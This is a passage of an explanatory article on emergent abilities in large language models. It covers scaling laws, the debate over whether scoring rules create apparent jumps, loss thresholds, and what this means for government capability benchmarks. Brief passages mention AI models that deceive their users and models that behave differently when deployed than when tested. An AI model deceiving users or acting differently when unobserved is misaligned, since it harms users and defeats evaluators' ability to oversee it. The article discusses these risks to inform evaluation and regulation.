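# Emergent capabilities in large AI models and whether government benchmarks can detect them

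## What counts as an emergent capability

An *emergent capability* of an AI model is an ability that smaller models of the same kind lack and larger ones have. The standard examples come from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For instance, a small model cannot add three-digit numbers, a model twice its size barely can, and a much larger one usually gets the sum right. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about how abrupt such changes are and whether they could have been predicted. This matters because governments and AI companies use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs. If abilities can appear in next year's model with no sign of them in this year's, then finding no dangerous abilities this year gives little assurance about the next model.

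### Scale, loss and benchmarks

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, which start out random. In training, an algorithm has the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, compares the prediction with what followed, and adjusts the parameters to make the right token more likely. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer on emergence that nobody writes in the rules of grammar or the fact that apples grow on trees. Developers specify the learning procedure and find out afterwards what the model can do.

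*Scale* is the size of a training effort, measured in parameters, training data or *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) lists GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens of text and 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. These measures don't always increase together. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as its predecessor Gopher but took about as much compute, because it trained on four times as much text.

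The usual measure of how well training has gone is the *pretraining loss*, the model's average error in predicting the next token. The error for a single token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the error is 0.69 when p is one half, 2.30 when p is one tenth, and zero when p is 1.

Loss falls with scale along a regular curve. A *scaling law* is a formula fitted to that curve, typically a power law such as L = a × C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from small models. Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line, so a developer can train a few small models, fit the line and extend it to predict the loss of a larger model before training it. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by about 11 percent. *Predictability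 and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, explains that parameters, data and compute have to grow together, since a shortage of one limits the gains from the others, and that the inherent unpredictability of text sets a floor on the loss.

Researchers use *benchmarks* to measure what models can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a *metric*, a rule that turns the model's outputs into a score. The widely used MMLU covers 57 subjects, and random guessing scores 25 percent. The same model can appear much more or less capable depending on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into getting its best performance. Testers can put worked examples in the prompt, tell the model to reason step by step, train it further on similar tasks (*fine-tuning*), or add a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools, memory and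 repeated attempts.

### The 2022 definition and its three claims

Wei and colleagues, most of them then at Google, call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models. Typically, they write, performance stays near random guessing up to some critical scale and then climbs well above it. They take the idea from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, call Wei and colleagues' definition the most used in the academic literature. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still starts from it, but notes that critics dispute the suddenness.

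CSET noted that the one-sentence definition requires only that the ability be new. The surrounding text adds suddenness and unpredictability, which attract most of the interest and alarm. There are therefore three claims: that an ability is new, that it appears suddenly, and that its appearance could not have been foreseen. Some of these can easily be true without the others.

GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt, was the first general-purpose model to beat specialised systems on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. Wei and colleagues note that new results like this are not necessarily emergent, because the scores had followed smooth, predictable curves.

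A change can also be sharp without being new or surprising. Water boils abruptly at 100 °C at sea level, but it is already steaming before then, and the boiling point is well known. Examples from language models are less clear-cut. Ganguli and colleagues describe Google models that write computer programs. The share of programs that solved a given problem rose from 6 to 13 percent when the model doubled in size, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase. This was a sharp improvement in something the smaller model could already do. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8 percent at 13 billion parameters to 80 percent at 175 billion. Researchers found that this jump could be calculated from the model's smoothly rising accuracy on single digits, but only after the jump was publicly known.

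The usual example of a forecast made in advance is GPT-4, for which OpenAI extrapolated some results from models with a thousandth of the compute. *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023) notes that the developers already knew their target test and had optimised training for predictability, whereas Wei and colleagues drew on a broad collection of tasks that nobody had planned for. The GPT-4 case therefore shows that developers can forecast results on a test they have chosen, but not that anyone has predicted a jump in capability.

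An ability can also improve gradually, with no sudden jump, and still surprise everyone. Ganguli and colleagues asked Anthropic's models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, using the same short descriptions that earlier researchers had given to people. They chose the task because they thought no language model should do it. Accuracy rose with model size, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63 percent, compared with 66 percent for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool. The largest model also showed a racial bias similar to that of COMPAS. Nobody had trained the models for this task, but anyone who thought to prompt them for it could have found the ability.

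All three claims depend on which smaller models are used for comparison and on how sensitive the test is. On 14 tasks where GPT-3 and Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored near random, a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's later PaLM did better than chance, perhaps because of better data. A test can also miss an ability that a smaller model has. The *resolution* of a test is the smallest success rate it can distinguish from zero, and a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will score zero on a hundred-question test nine times out of ten.

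How sharp a jump looks depends on how many model sizes there are to compare. On MMLU, Gopher's accuracy appears to leap from guessing to 60 percent, but the family has no model between 7 billion and 280 billion parameters, a forty-fold gap. *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* argues that models of intermediate size would probably reveal a smooth transition. In the 2022 paper, "could not have been foreseen" means that extrapolating from small models' performance would not have predicted the ability, though another method might have.

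Some scientists object to defining emergence by a model's behaviour and would look inside the network instead. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) explain in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that in physics and biology, emergence means a system has reorganised so that a new and simpler description predicts its behaviour, as fluid dynamics describes water without tracking molecules. The change need not be abrupt. They would reserve the word for cases where researchers find such a compressed structure inside the network. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) also wants researchers to focus on internal dynamics rather than outward behaviour, though he is much readier to grant that the networks have emergent properties. These are fair objections to the vocabulary. Berti and colleagues point out that most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued remain untested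 by the stricter standard. However, a regulator mostly needs to know what a model can do and when, so the behavioural definition is adequate, provided its three claims are kept separate.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A *capability* is what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it, while a *propensity* is what it tends to do unprompted. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warn in a footnote to *Frontier AI Regulation* that a system with "the ability and the propensity" to deceive its users could be extremely hard to control. Either alone is less worrying. A model that can deceive but has no tendency to is a risk mainly when someone wants to use it to deceive.

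Capabilities and propensities call for different tests. A capability test should push the model as far as possible, and a single unambiguous success is strong evidence that the model has the capability. A propensity test needs ordinary conditions and enough trials to estimate a rate, so pushing the model would invalidate the result. Propensities can also change with scale. Ganguli and colleagues found that the toxicity of generated text rose smoothly with model size, but this describes what the models tended to write and doesn't show how toxic they could be on request.

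### Sizes, training runs and releases

The word "jump" can also refer to different observations. Wei and colleagues compare finished models of different sizes, ideally from one family with similar data and methods, so that scale is the main difference. A jump can also occur within a single training run, when a model of fixed size suddenly starts getting a task right. Ganguli and colleagues mention this for small algorithmic tasks, where researchers call it "grokking". Developers can detect this kind of jump by saving and testing the model at intervals during training.

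The public and most officials see the difference between one product and its successor. Almost everything changes at once between releases, including size, data, training methods and attached tools. A big improvement may come from a smooth trend over a long gap, and it may owe little to scale. In OpenAI's InstructGPT work, for example, human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model improved with fine-tuning and human feedback to much larger ones. An improvement that does not come from a better base model is a *non-model gain*, and it can arrive at any time, with no training run for a regulator to notice.

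For safety, the difference in capability between one release and the next may still be the one to manage. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers avoid large jumps in capability between model generations. A company can partly control the size of those jumps even if the underlying curve is steep.

### Why policy cares

Ganguli and colleagues describe a paradox in which a company can predict the overall loss of its next model well enough to justify the cost of training it, but cannot predict what the model will do on a particular task. They compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are steadier than single days. Any one task is a tiny part of everything the model learns to predict, so performance on it can change abruptly while the average changes smoothly. The predictable overall loss attracts investment, but the unpredictable performance on specific tasks makes the consequences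 hard to anticipate. They say that, anecdotally, abrupt jumps occur in a minority of tasks but are not especially rare.

A year later Anderljung and colleagues, a group drawn from universities, think tanks and AI companies, based a case for regulation partly on this. Their "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" is that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, in development or after release. The sources include jumps in ability with scale, the number of tasks a general-purpose model might be good at, the prompts and tools that users discover later, and the possibility that a model behaves differently in use than it did in testing. Once a model is released, a missed ability is also hard to contain, because users get round safeguards and models spread. Within a week of Meta announcing its LLaMA model in February 2023, people had posted its parameters on several websites in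 breach of its licence.

Little of this depends on a sharp jump. The reoffending predictions grew gradually, but a gradual rise gives no warning if nobody measures it. Even a sharp change gives plenty of warning if somebody has forecast it. Sharp jumps do harm by shortening the time between the first visible sign of an ability and its full strength, but for a regulator the lack of foresight is the more basic problem.

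The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which over 100 experts contributed, states that even developers still often find it difficult to predict how models acquire new capabilities, according to the extract in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

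### Governance benchmarks

A *governance benchmark* is a test whose result is meant to inform or trigger a decision by a regulator or under a company's safety policy. Anderljung and colleagues want such results to determine whether and how a developer may release a model, with outcomes ranging from unrestricted release to no release. That requires a *capability threshold*, a stated level of a dangerous ability at which someone has to act. A *compute threshold* instead imposes duties based on the amount of training compute, regardless of what the model can do. A research benchmark mainly has to rank models, so it can use mild elicitation, as long as every model gets the same, and questions unrelated to harm.

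When a decision depends on a benchmark score, low scores matter most, but they are hard to interpret. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives the example of a hundred tests for lying. One lie is strong evidence that the model can lie, but a hundred honest answers show only that it did not lie in those hundred situations. If the tests were a random sample of the situations that matter, zero lies in a hundred would put the true rate below about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence, since 0.97^100 is roughly 0.05. That limit is too high to be reassuring for a rare and catastrophic behaviour, and nobody can randomly sample situations that have not happened yet.

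A negative result is therefore informative only if the testers tried about as hard as a determined user will, with some margin for techniques that users have yet to invent. The result must also come early enough to act on. CSET cites trials that tested whether language models help people plan biological attacks. Researchers took almost a year after GPT-4's release to develop and run them. The trials found little sign of help, but a worrying result would have come long after the model was in public use. The score must also reflect what the model can do in practice. If test questions have leaked into the training data, a high score may reflect memory, which makes model rankings unreliable and could cause a false alarm in a governance test.

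Even a benchmark with all these strengths measures only the abilities its designers thought to include. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues asked for evaluations that look for capabilities nobody has listed yet, for instance by searching across many prompts.

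## How a scoring rule can turn gradual improvement into a jump

Many of the jumps that started the argument about emergence come from BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tasks that 450 researchers assembled to test what language models can do. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) reports that larger models did steadily better on most of the tasks, but that on others the score stayed near zero for a while and then jumped. Two members of Wei's team sorted the tasks by hand to decide which ones counted as emergent, and the team admits that calling a score "near random" leaves room for judgement.

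Arithmetic is the best-known case. One BIG-Bench task mixes addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers with multiplication of two-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it over several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then the score rose at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP (13 billion parameters). LaMDA's score rose in the same way at 10^23 FLOP (68 billion parameters). The largest GPT-3, trained with 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, was the first GPT-3 model to do sums with four- and five-digit numbers. Models of roughly these sizes were also the first to unscramble the letters of a word or answer questions in Persian.

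Models needed more training compute to beat chance on a test called Word in Context. The task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing gets half the questions right. Even the largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla, trained with up to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that the cause was the model's design, which reads text only from left to right, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the left-to-right design and beat chance at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP and 540 billion parameters, which showed that GPT-3's developers had been wrong to blame the design.

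### From loss to exact match

Three Stanford researchers, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that jumps like the arithmetic one come mainly from the way researchers mark the answers. Their argument starts from the scaling law. Suppose the loss on the tokens of an answer falls with the number of parameters N as a power law:

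loss = a × N^(−b)

If a model gives the right token probability p, its loss on that token is −log p, so p = exp(−loss). As models grow, p rises smoothly towards 1.

Now mark the answers by *exact match*, which gives a point if every token is right and nothing otherwise. Let L stand for the number of tokens in the answer (not for the loss). If the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others, its chance of a point is p multiplied by itself L times:

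exact-match score ≈ p^L = exp(−L × loss)

Compare this with a rule that counts mistakes. *Token edit distance* is the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one, and on average it comes to about L × (1 − p). For an answer of ten tokens, the two rules give very different pictures of the same models:

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Loss per token | Wrong tokens out of ten, on average | Exact-match score | Chance that a 100-question test shows zero |
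|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% | almost none |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% | almost none |

A model in the top row gets half of its tokens right but will usually score zero on a 100-question test, as if it couldn't do the task at all. By the third row, the average number of wrong tokens has fallen from five to one, which looks like ordinary progress, but the exact-match score has risen from one in a thousand to about one in three. Schaeffer and colleagues add that two other factors make the jump look sharper. Small tests can't measure the low scores at the bottom accurately, and researchers usually have only a few large models, so the steep part of the curve is based on one or two points.

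The formula also explains why success on the longer sums came later. Exact-match accuracy depends only on L times the loss, so a model has to halve its loss to do as well on an answer twice as long.

In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares the effect to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump rises a little with each week of training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle stays at zero for months and then rises sharply.

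Multiple-choice marking produces jumps in another way. A model gets a full point if it gives the right answer a higher probability than any other option, and no points otherwise. If three models of increasing size put 30, 45 and 55 percent on the right answer to a two-option question, they score 0, 0 and 1. Their *Brier score*, which for a question like this is the squared gap between 1 and the probability on the right answer, would go from 0.49 to 0.30 to 0.20. Over a whole test, the total number of points rises gradually with model size, unless the models pass 50 percent on most of the questions at about the same size.

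### How much the formula explains

GPT-3's scores allow a rough check. Berti and colleagues note that a version with 6 billion parameters scored 1 percent on three-digit addition, before the leap from 8 to 80 percent. If every answer had three digits and the model got each digit right independently, its accuracy on single digits would be the cube root of each score, or 22, 43 and 93 percent. That is still a steep climb, but a person who saw 22 and 43 percent would expect the next figure to be a good deal higher, whereas 80 percent would have been hard to guess from 1 and 8.

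The scaling law for the overall loss can't account for a climb that steep, though. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) extend the same derivation to training compute in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. They calculate that halving the loss (counting only the part that training can remove) takes roughly 90 times the compute on the scaling law fitted to Chinchilla. At that rate, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9, which means cutting the loss to less than a sixth, would take some 200,000 times the compute. GPT-3 went from about 43 to 93 percent of digits right with about 13 times the compute.

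So the models were learning the digits of sums far faster than text in general. The scaling law does not guarantee that this faster learning is smooth, because it describes only the average over all kinds of text. Schaeffer and colleagues say they use the power law only for illustration. But their explanation requires accuracy on the task's own tokens to rise gradually, and only measurements on that task can establish this.

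### The same answers, marked differently

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore rescored GPT-3's answers. They used the four sizes open to the public in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After two worked examples, each model multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. The familiar jump appeared under exact match when the correct answer had four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same answers by token edit distance, performance improved gradually with model size.

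They then kept exact match but added more test questions. Every model, including the smallest, now scored above chance. Scores also fell by a roughly constant factor for each extra digit in the answer, as p^L predicts. This is good evidence that the small models had scored zero because the original test had too few questions to measure their low accuracy.

Berti and colleagues object to nearly every part of this. They write that edit distance is a strange measure of arithmetic, since a model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also find the supposedly smooth curves irregular in places, and point out that the plot with more test data has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent look flatter. Schaeffer and colleagues say that their mathematical model matches the data "qualitatively", but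 give no error bounds or statistical test.

Edit distance is a poor way to grade sums, but Schaeffer and colleagues need it only to show that the tokens were improving before the score moved. The objection about the axis is stronger, because a rise from 10 percent to nearly 100 is a big jump in what a user gets from the model, however it is plotted. The formula also predicts that jump, so neither side should deny it. The experiment's biggest weakness is that it has only four models, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap. That is too few to establish whether the curve is smooth or broken.

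Schaeffer and colleagues also examined published results from across BIG-Bench. They reasoned that if emergence is a property of the model and the task, it should appear under any sensible marking rule. For each combination of task, rule and model family, they computed an *emergence score*, which is the gap between the best and worst results divided by the typical change from one model size to the next. Possible emergence appeared under at most 5 of the 39 preferred rules for BIG-Bench tasks. In the hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, over 92 percent of the cases were scored by either exact match or multiple-choice marking.

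Berti and colleagues think the cut-off was too high. By their account, a combination had to score above 100 to count as emergent. Four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would get only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. The hand-labelled list doesn't depend on this cut-off, so the 92 percent figure is more robust. But if exact match and multiple choice are also the most common scoring rules in BIG-Bench, many of the emergent cases would fall under them whatever the cause, so the percentage alone can't show whether those rules caused the jumps.

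A direct comparison avoids this difficulty. LaMDA's outputs were available through BIG-Bench, so Schaeffer and colleagues picked tasks on which its score jumped under multiple-choice marking and re-marked the outputs with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared. This is the right kind of test for multiple-choice tasks, but by Berti and colleagues' count it covered only three.

Anyone who searches enough performance curves for sudden rises will also find some that are only noise. By Schaeffer and colleagues' count, BIG-Bench has over 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families, which gives tens of thousands of combinations to search.

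Their last experiment tried to create jumps in vision models, which had shown no emergent abilities that the researchers knew of. In small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs, the average error falls smoothly as the networks grow. When the researchers counted only the photographs whose error was below a fixed limit, an abrupt "reconstruction ability" appeared for some choices of limit. Networks that classify handwritten characters or digits showed similar jumps when they earned a point only for getting every image in a set right.

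These results show that a scoring rule alone can produce a convincing jump, but they can't show that it caused any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues did not rescore Word in Context, the task on which improvement had taken longest to appear. The outputs of most model families were not public.

### What partial credit leaves unexplained

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation in their original paper, a year earlier. They agreed that requiring an exact match on a long answer could make small, accumulating improvements look like emergence. But they called this "at best an incomplete explanation", because many of their examples were classification tasks such as Word in Context, where the model picks from a few options and one wrong token can't spoil an otherwise correct answer. They also noted that in problems with several steps of reasoning, the quality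 of the intermediate steps rises suddenly above random, which can't be explained by marking only the final answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues have an answer on classification, because multiple-choice marking is also all-or-nothing and accounts for more of the claimed cases of emergence than any other scoring rule. They say less about the intermediate steps.

Wei and colleagues had also plotted LaMDA's loss on the correct answers beside its score for six BIG-Bench tasks. On all six, the loss was already falling at sizes where the score was still at chance, so the small models were improving in a way that the score hid. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues' account. However, the plots did not show in advance where the score would start to rise. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss at first fell on the wrong options as well as on the right one, and the score rose only when the two losses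 diverged at a certain size. The loss on the right answer alone showed steady progress but gave no sign of when that would happen. On some other tasks, the jump remained even with partial credit, as it has in later experiments.

Jason Wei questions the value of the smoother measure in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post written after the Stanford paper. He argues that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is still wrong, and any scheme for partial credit would be arbitrary. He grants that a smooth measure would matter a great deal if it let researchers predict results on the all-or-nothing one, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it did. He notes that GPT-4's loss was forecast successfully, but writes that some other behaviour can't be predicted even from a model with half the compute.

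Barak accepts that many abrupt curves disappear under another measure, but he doesn't think all emergent abilities are a mirage. In a long chain of reasoning, one wrong step can make everything after it wrong, so the task requires every step to be right, and the probability of that rises sharply, as the formula shows. The steps of addition are well known, but people may not know how to divide a harder task into simpler, predictable parts, especially before any model has solved it. So even a developer who can predict the next model's loss exactly may be unable to say which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not. This seems the most serious of the replies, because Barak doesn't dispute Schaeffer and colleagues' mathematics but denies that it helps with the tasks people most want to forecast.

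Knowing the list of steps isn't enough to calculate a score either, because the steps are not independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede this in a footnote and say that treating the steps as independent still matches the observed jumps qualitatively. But a score calculated this way can be far too high or far too low. For the baseline case of independent steps, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that at 99 percent accuracy per step, the chance of a faultless run drops below half at the 69th step.

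Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that pairs words with numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, had gone wrong in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Raising first-turn accuracy to the power of the number of turns would have predicted a far higher score. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards, but models that reason in writing before they answer did not.

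*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) reports the opposite error. It tests AI systems on chains of up to 20 office-style jobs, in which each job depends on earlier ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 percent of the jobs when tested on them individually, which predicts that it would complete about 35 percent of 20-job chains, but it completed 72.7 percent. Some of the difference is probably real competence, and some comes from the scoring, because the test checks only a chain's last job and the earlier results that later jobs need.

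### New, sudden or unforeseeable

The scoring-rule explanation weakens the claim of suddenness more than the other two claims in the 2022 idea of emergence. When an answer has several tokens and is marked correct only if all of them are right, gradual improvement will look like a jump. The arithmetic results fit this account well. The mechanism is also plausible for multiple-choice tasks, but there is little direct evidence for it. Schaeffer and colleagues write that nothing in their paper should suggest that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that the earlier claims may well be a mirage.

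A claim that an ability is new is incomplete without a success rate. Smaller versions of GPT-3 could do four-digit sums, but only very occasionally. Whether succeeding once in a thousand attempts counts as having an ability depends on the user. A model with that success rate is useless to someone who needs one right answer and can't check it. But it has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts, which may be enough for a patient user who can recognise success.

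People have overstated the argument most when discussing prediction. In *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Schaeffer says of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". Koyejo told Quanta Magazine that the transition is much more predictable than people think. The experiments don't support claims this strong, because every smooth curve in them includes the large models whose performance it was supposed to make predictable. A curve drawn through existing results only describes them. To make a forecast, the researchers would have had to choose the smooth measure beforehand, extend it from the small models alone, convert it into the score that matters and then wait for the large model's result.

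Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a related objection, telling Quanta Magazine that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which measures will show an abrupt improvement, or when, and "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable". The argument does make prediction possible in principle, because a count of wrong tokens shows a trend that can be extrapolated even while the scores are all zero. In 2024, Schaeffer and other co-authors studied how well this works in practice.

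A jump produced by the scoring rule can also reflect a real danger. Suppose a model is writing a program to break into a computer, and the program fails if any one of its ten commands is wrong. The all-or-nothing score describes this danger well, because a model that gets nine out of ten commands right on average is several hundred times as likely to succeed on a single attempt as one that gets five right. Other harms build up gradually. If a model writes misleading messages, each reader it convinces adds to the damage, so partial credit describes that harm better.

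Fogelson and colleagues make the same point with two software engineers. One checks a coding model's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so her measure cannot rise above 100 percent. The other wants the longest job the model can finish at a tolerable error rate, which has no upper limit. Progress across the same series of models seems to slow by her measure but continue by his. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that policymakers must decide which measure reflects what they care about before basing policy on a trend. For the break-in program, that means keeping both the all-or-nothing score, to judge how dangerous a model is today, and a score for the separate steps, to detect improvement while the all-or-nothing score is still zero.

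## Jumps that remain under smooth scoring

A score for the separate steps of a task gives early warning only if it improves before the all-or-nothing score does, as it did in Schaeffer and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. Other researchers have since found tasks on which a smooth score also stays at chance level before it starts to rise, and tasks on which models trained the same way fall into two groups, those that can do the task and those that can't.

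### A threshold in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. The group, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. All the models had the same design, mixture of text and way of splitting text into tokens, so their losses were comparable.

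Du and colleagues tested models of three sizes on twelve benchmarks and found that models with the same loss got about the same score, whatever their size. A small model trained for a long time did as well as a larger one trained briefly to the same loss. When they plotted the scores against training compute instead, the curves for the three sizes differed on most tasks.

Scores on eight of the benchmarks, including TriviaQA, improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese collection of exam questions), and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. On these, all three models scored at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a probability of about 11 percent on the right next token. The 28 smaller models, each trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on all four.

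Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two smooth measures. The first, the probability that the model gave to the right option, showed the same threshold. The second, the Brier score, started to improve earlier, but they argue that this early improvement had nothing to do with knowledge. Their version sums the squared errors over all four options. A model that always puts 100 percent on option A scores 1.5 on average, and one that always puts 25 percent on each option scores 0.75. Neither model's answers depend on the question, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 shows only that a model has stopped being overconfident. The models got below 0.75 only after the loss had passed the threshold.

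They make the same objection to the BIG-Bench tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues made jumps disappear. By their calculation, only the largest model had a better Brier score on those tasks than random guessing. The calculation depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled their scores, so it casts doubt on that result but doesn't refute it.

A threshold in the loss also explains why abilities seem to appear at a particular model size. With a fixed amount of training text, the loss follows

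L = L∞ + (N0 / N)^α

where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the floor on the loss, and N0 and α are constants. If an ability appears once the loss drops below some value η, it appears once the model has more than

N = N0 × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

parameters, which is the pattern that Wei and colleagues had described.

Past the threshold, though, scores climbed gradually, so Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve rather than a leap from failure to mastery. This bend refutes the idea that a smooth score always shows progress in advance, but it is a much milder kind of emergence than GPT-3's jump on three-digit addition.

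The evidence for the threshold is also narrow, because it comes from one training run at each of three model sizes. Du and colleagues couldn't look for the threshold in two public model families, because the largest Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers had not published the intermediate results. The 2.2 figure doesn't apply to other developers' models, since loss depends on the text and how it is split into tokens. Du and colleagues also scored GSM8K only by exact match, so the need to get every token right may explain part of that result.

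The question format may explain much of the jump on MMLU. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh, Schaeffer, Koyejo and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. In the standard format, where the prompt lists four options and the model picks a letter, the models averaged 25.9 percent, barely above guessing. When the researchers left out the list and checked which of the four full answers each model gave the highest probability, the average rose to 37.5 percent. The models had learned some of the material but couldn't yet handle the lettered options.

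Madaan and colleagues also trained a model with 13 billion parameters for longer. On the standard format, both its accuracy and its smooth score (the probability it assigned to the right answer) jumped after about 800 billion tokens. Asking the question in a different way would have given evaluators warning of this jump, but using a smoother score would not.

### Two clusters of training runs

Studies of scaling usually train one model at each size. But the result depends partly on the *random seed*, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured how much the seed matters by training the same small models hundreds of times.

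Their main task was long addition. The researchers trained the models on sums with up to 35 digits and tested them on sums with 40. To make this feasible, the models wrote their answers backwards and had markers to help line up the digits. The researchers varied the number and width of the layers, and at every size they trained 200 models, each with a different random seed.

Every run failed at the smallest model sizes. At many of the larger sizes, the runs formed a *bimodal* distribution, with one cluster at high accuracy and another at low accuracy. As the models grew, the share of runs with more than 20 percent accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs both mostly rose gradually. However, the most common result jumped from failure to success at one size.

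An example with invented numbers shows how a smooth trend can produce this jump. Suppose a successful run scores 90 percent and a failed one scores 5, and that the chance of success rises steadily over six model sizes:

| Model size | Chance of a successful run | Average score over many runs | Likeliest score of a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 5% | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 15% | 18 | 5 |
| 3 | 35% | 35 | 5 |
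| 4 | 60% | 56 | 90 |
| 5 | 80% | 73 | 90 |
| 6 (largest) | 95% | 86 | 90 |

If a laboratory trains one model per size, its most likely series of results is the one in the last column, with a jump between the third and fourth sizes. About six in ten such laboratories would see one clean jump, though not all at the same size. Nearly all the others would see at least one larger model do worse than a smaller one.

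Zhao and colleagues found the same variety in their real runs. On a counting task, with the same data and settings, some seeds produced a sudden jump with model size and others produced a nearly straight line. Average accuracy fell for a while as the models got wider because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving throughout.

Luck can't explain one abrupt change in the experiments. On long addition, highly successful runs first appeared, suddenly, when the models reached three layers or the second-smallest width. Zhao and colleagues take this to be the minimum capacity the task requires. It was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so anyone with a single run per size would probably have placed the start of the ability at too large a size.

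Exact match is a very harsh way to mark a 40-digit sum, so they repeated the analysis with a score based on the model's loss on the worst token in each sum, averaged over the test. The two clusters remained. This score is continuous but still strict, because one bad digit can determine the score for a whole sum. They chose it because errors were rare and an average over all the digits would have hidden the failures. A sceptic could reply that an average over all the digits is the partial credit that Schaeffer and colleagues recommend. The strict score may well widen the gap between the clusters, but it can't explain why identical recipes produce some models that add correctly and others that don't.

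Repeating the experiment with a full-sized language model would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took finished models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU training questions. They did this 80 times per mixture for the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

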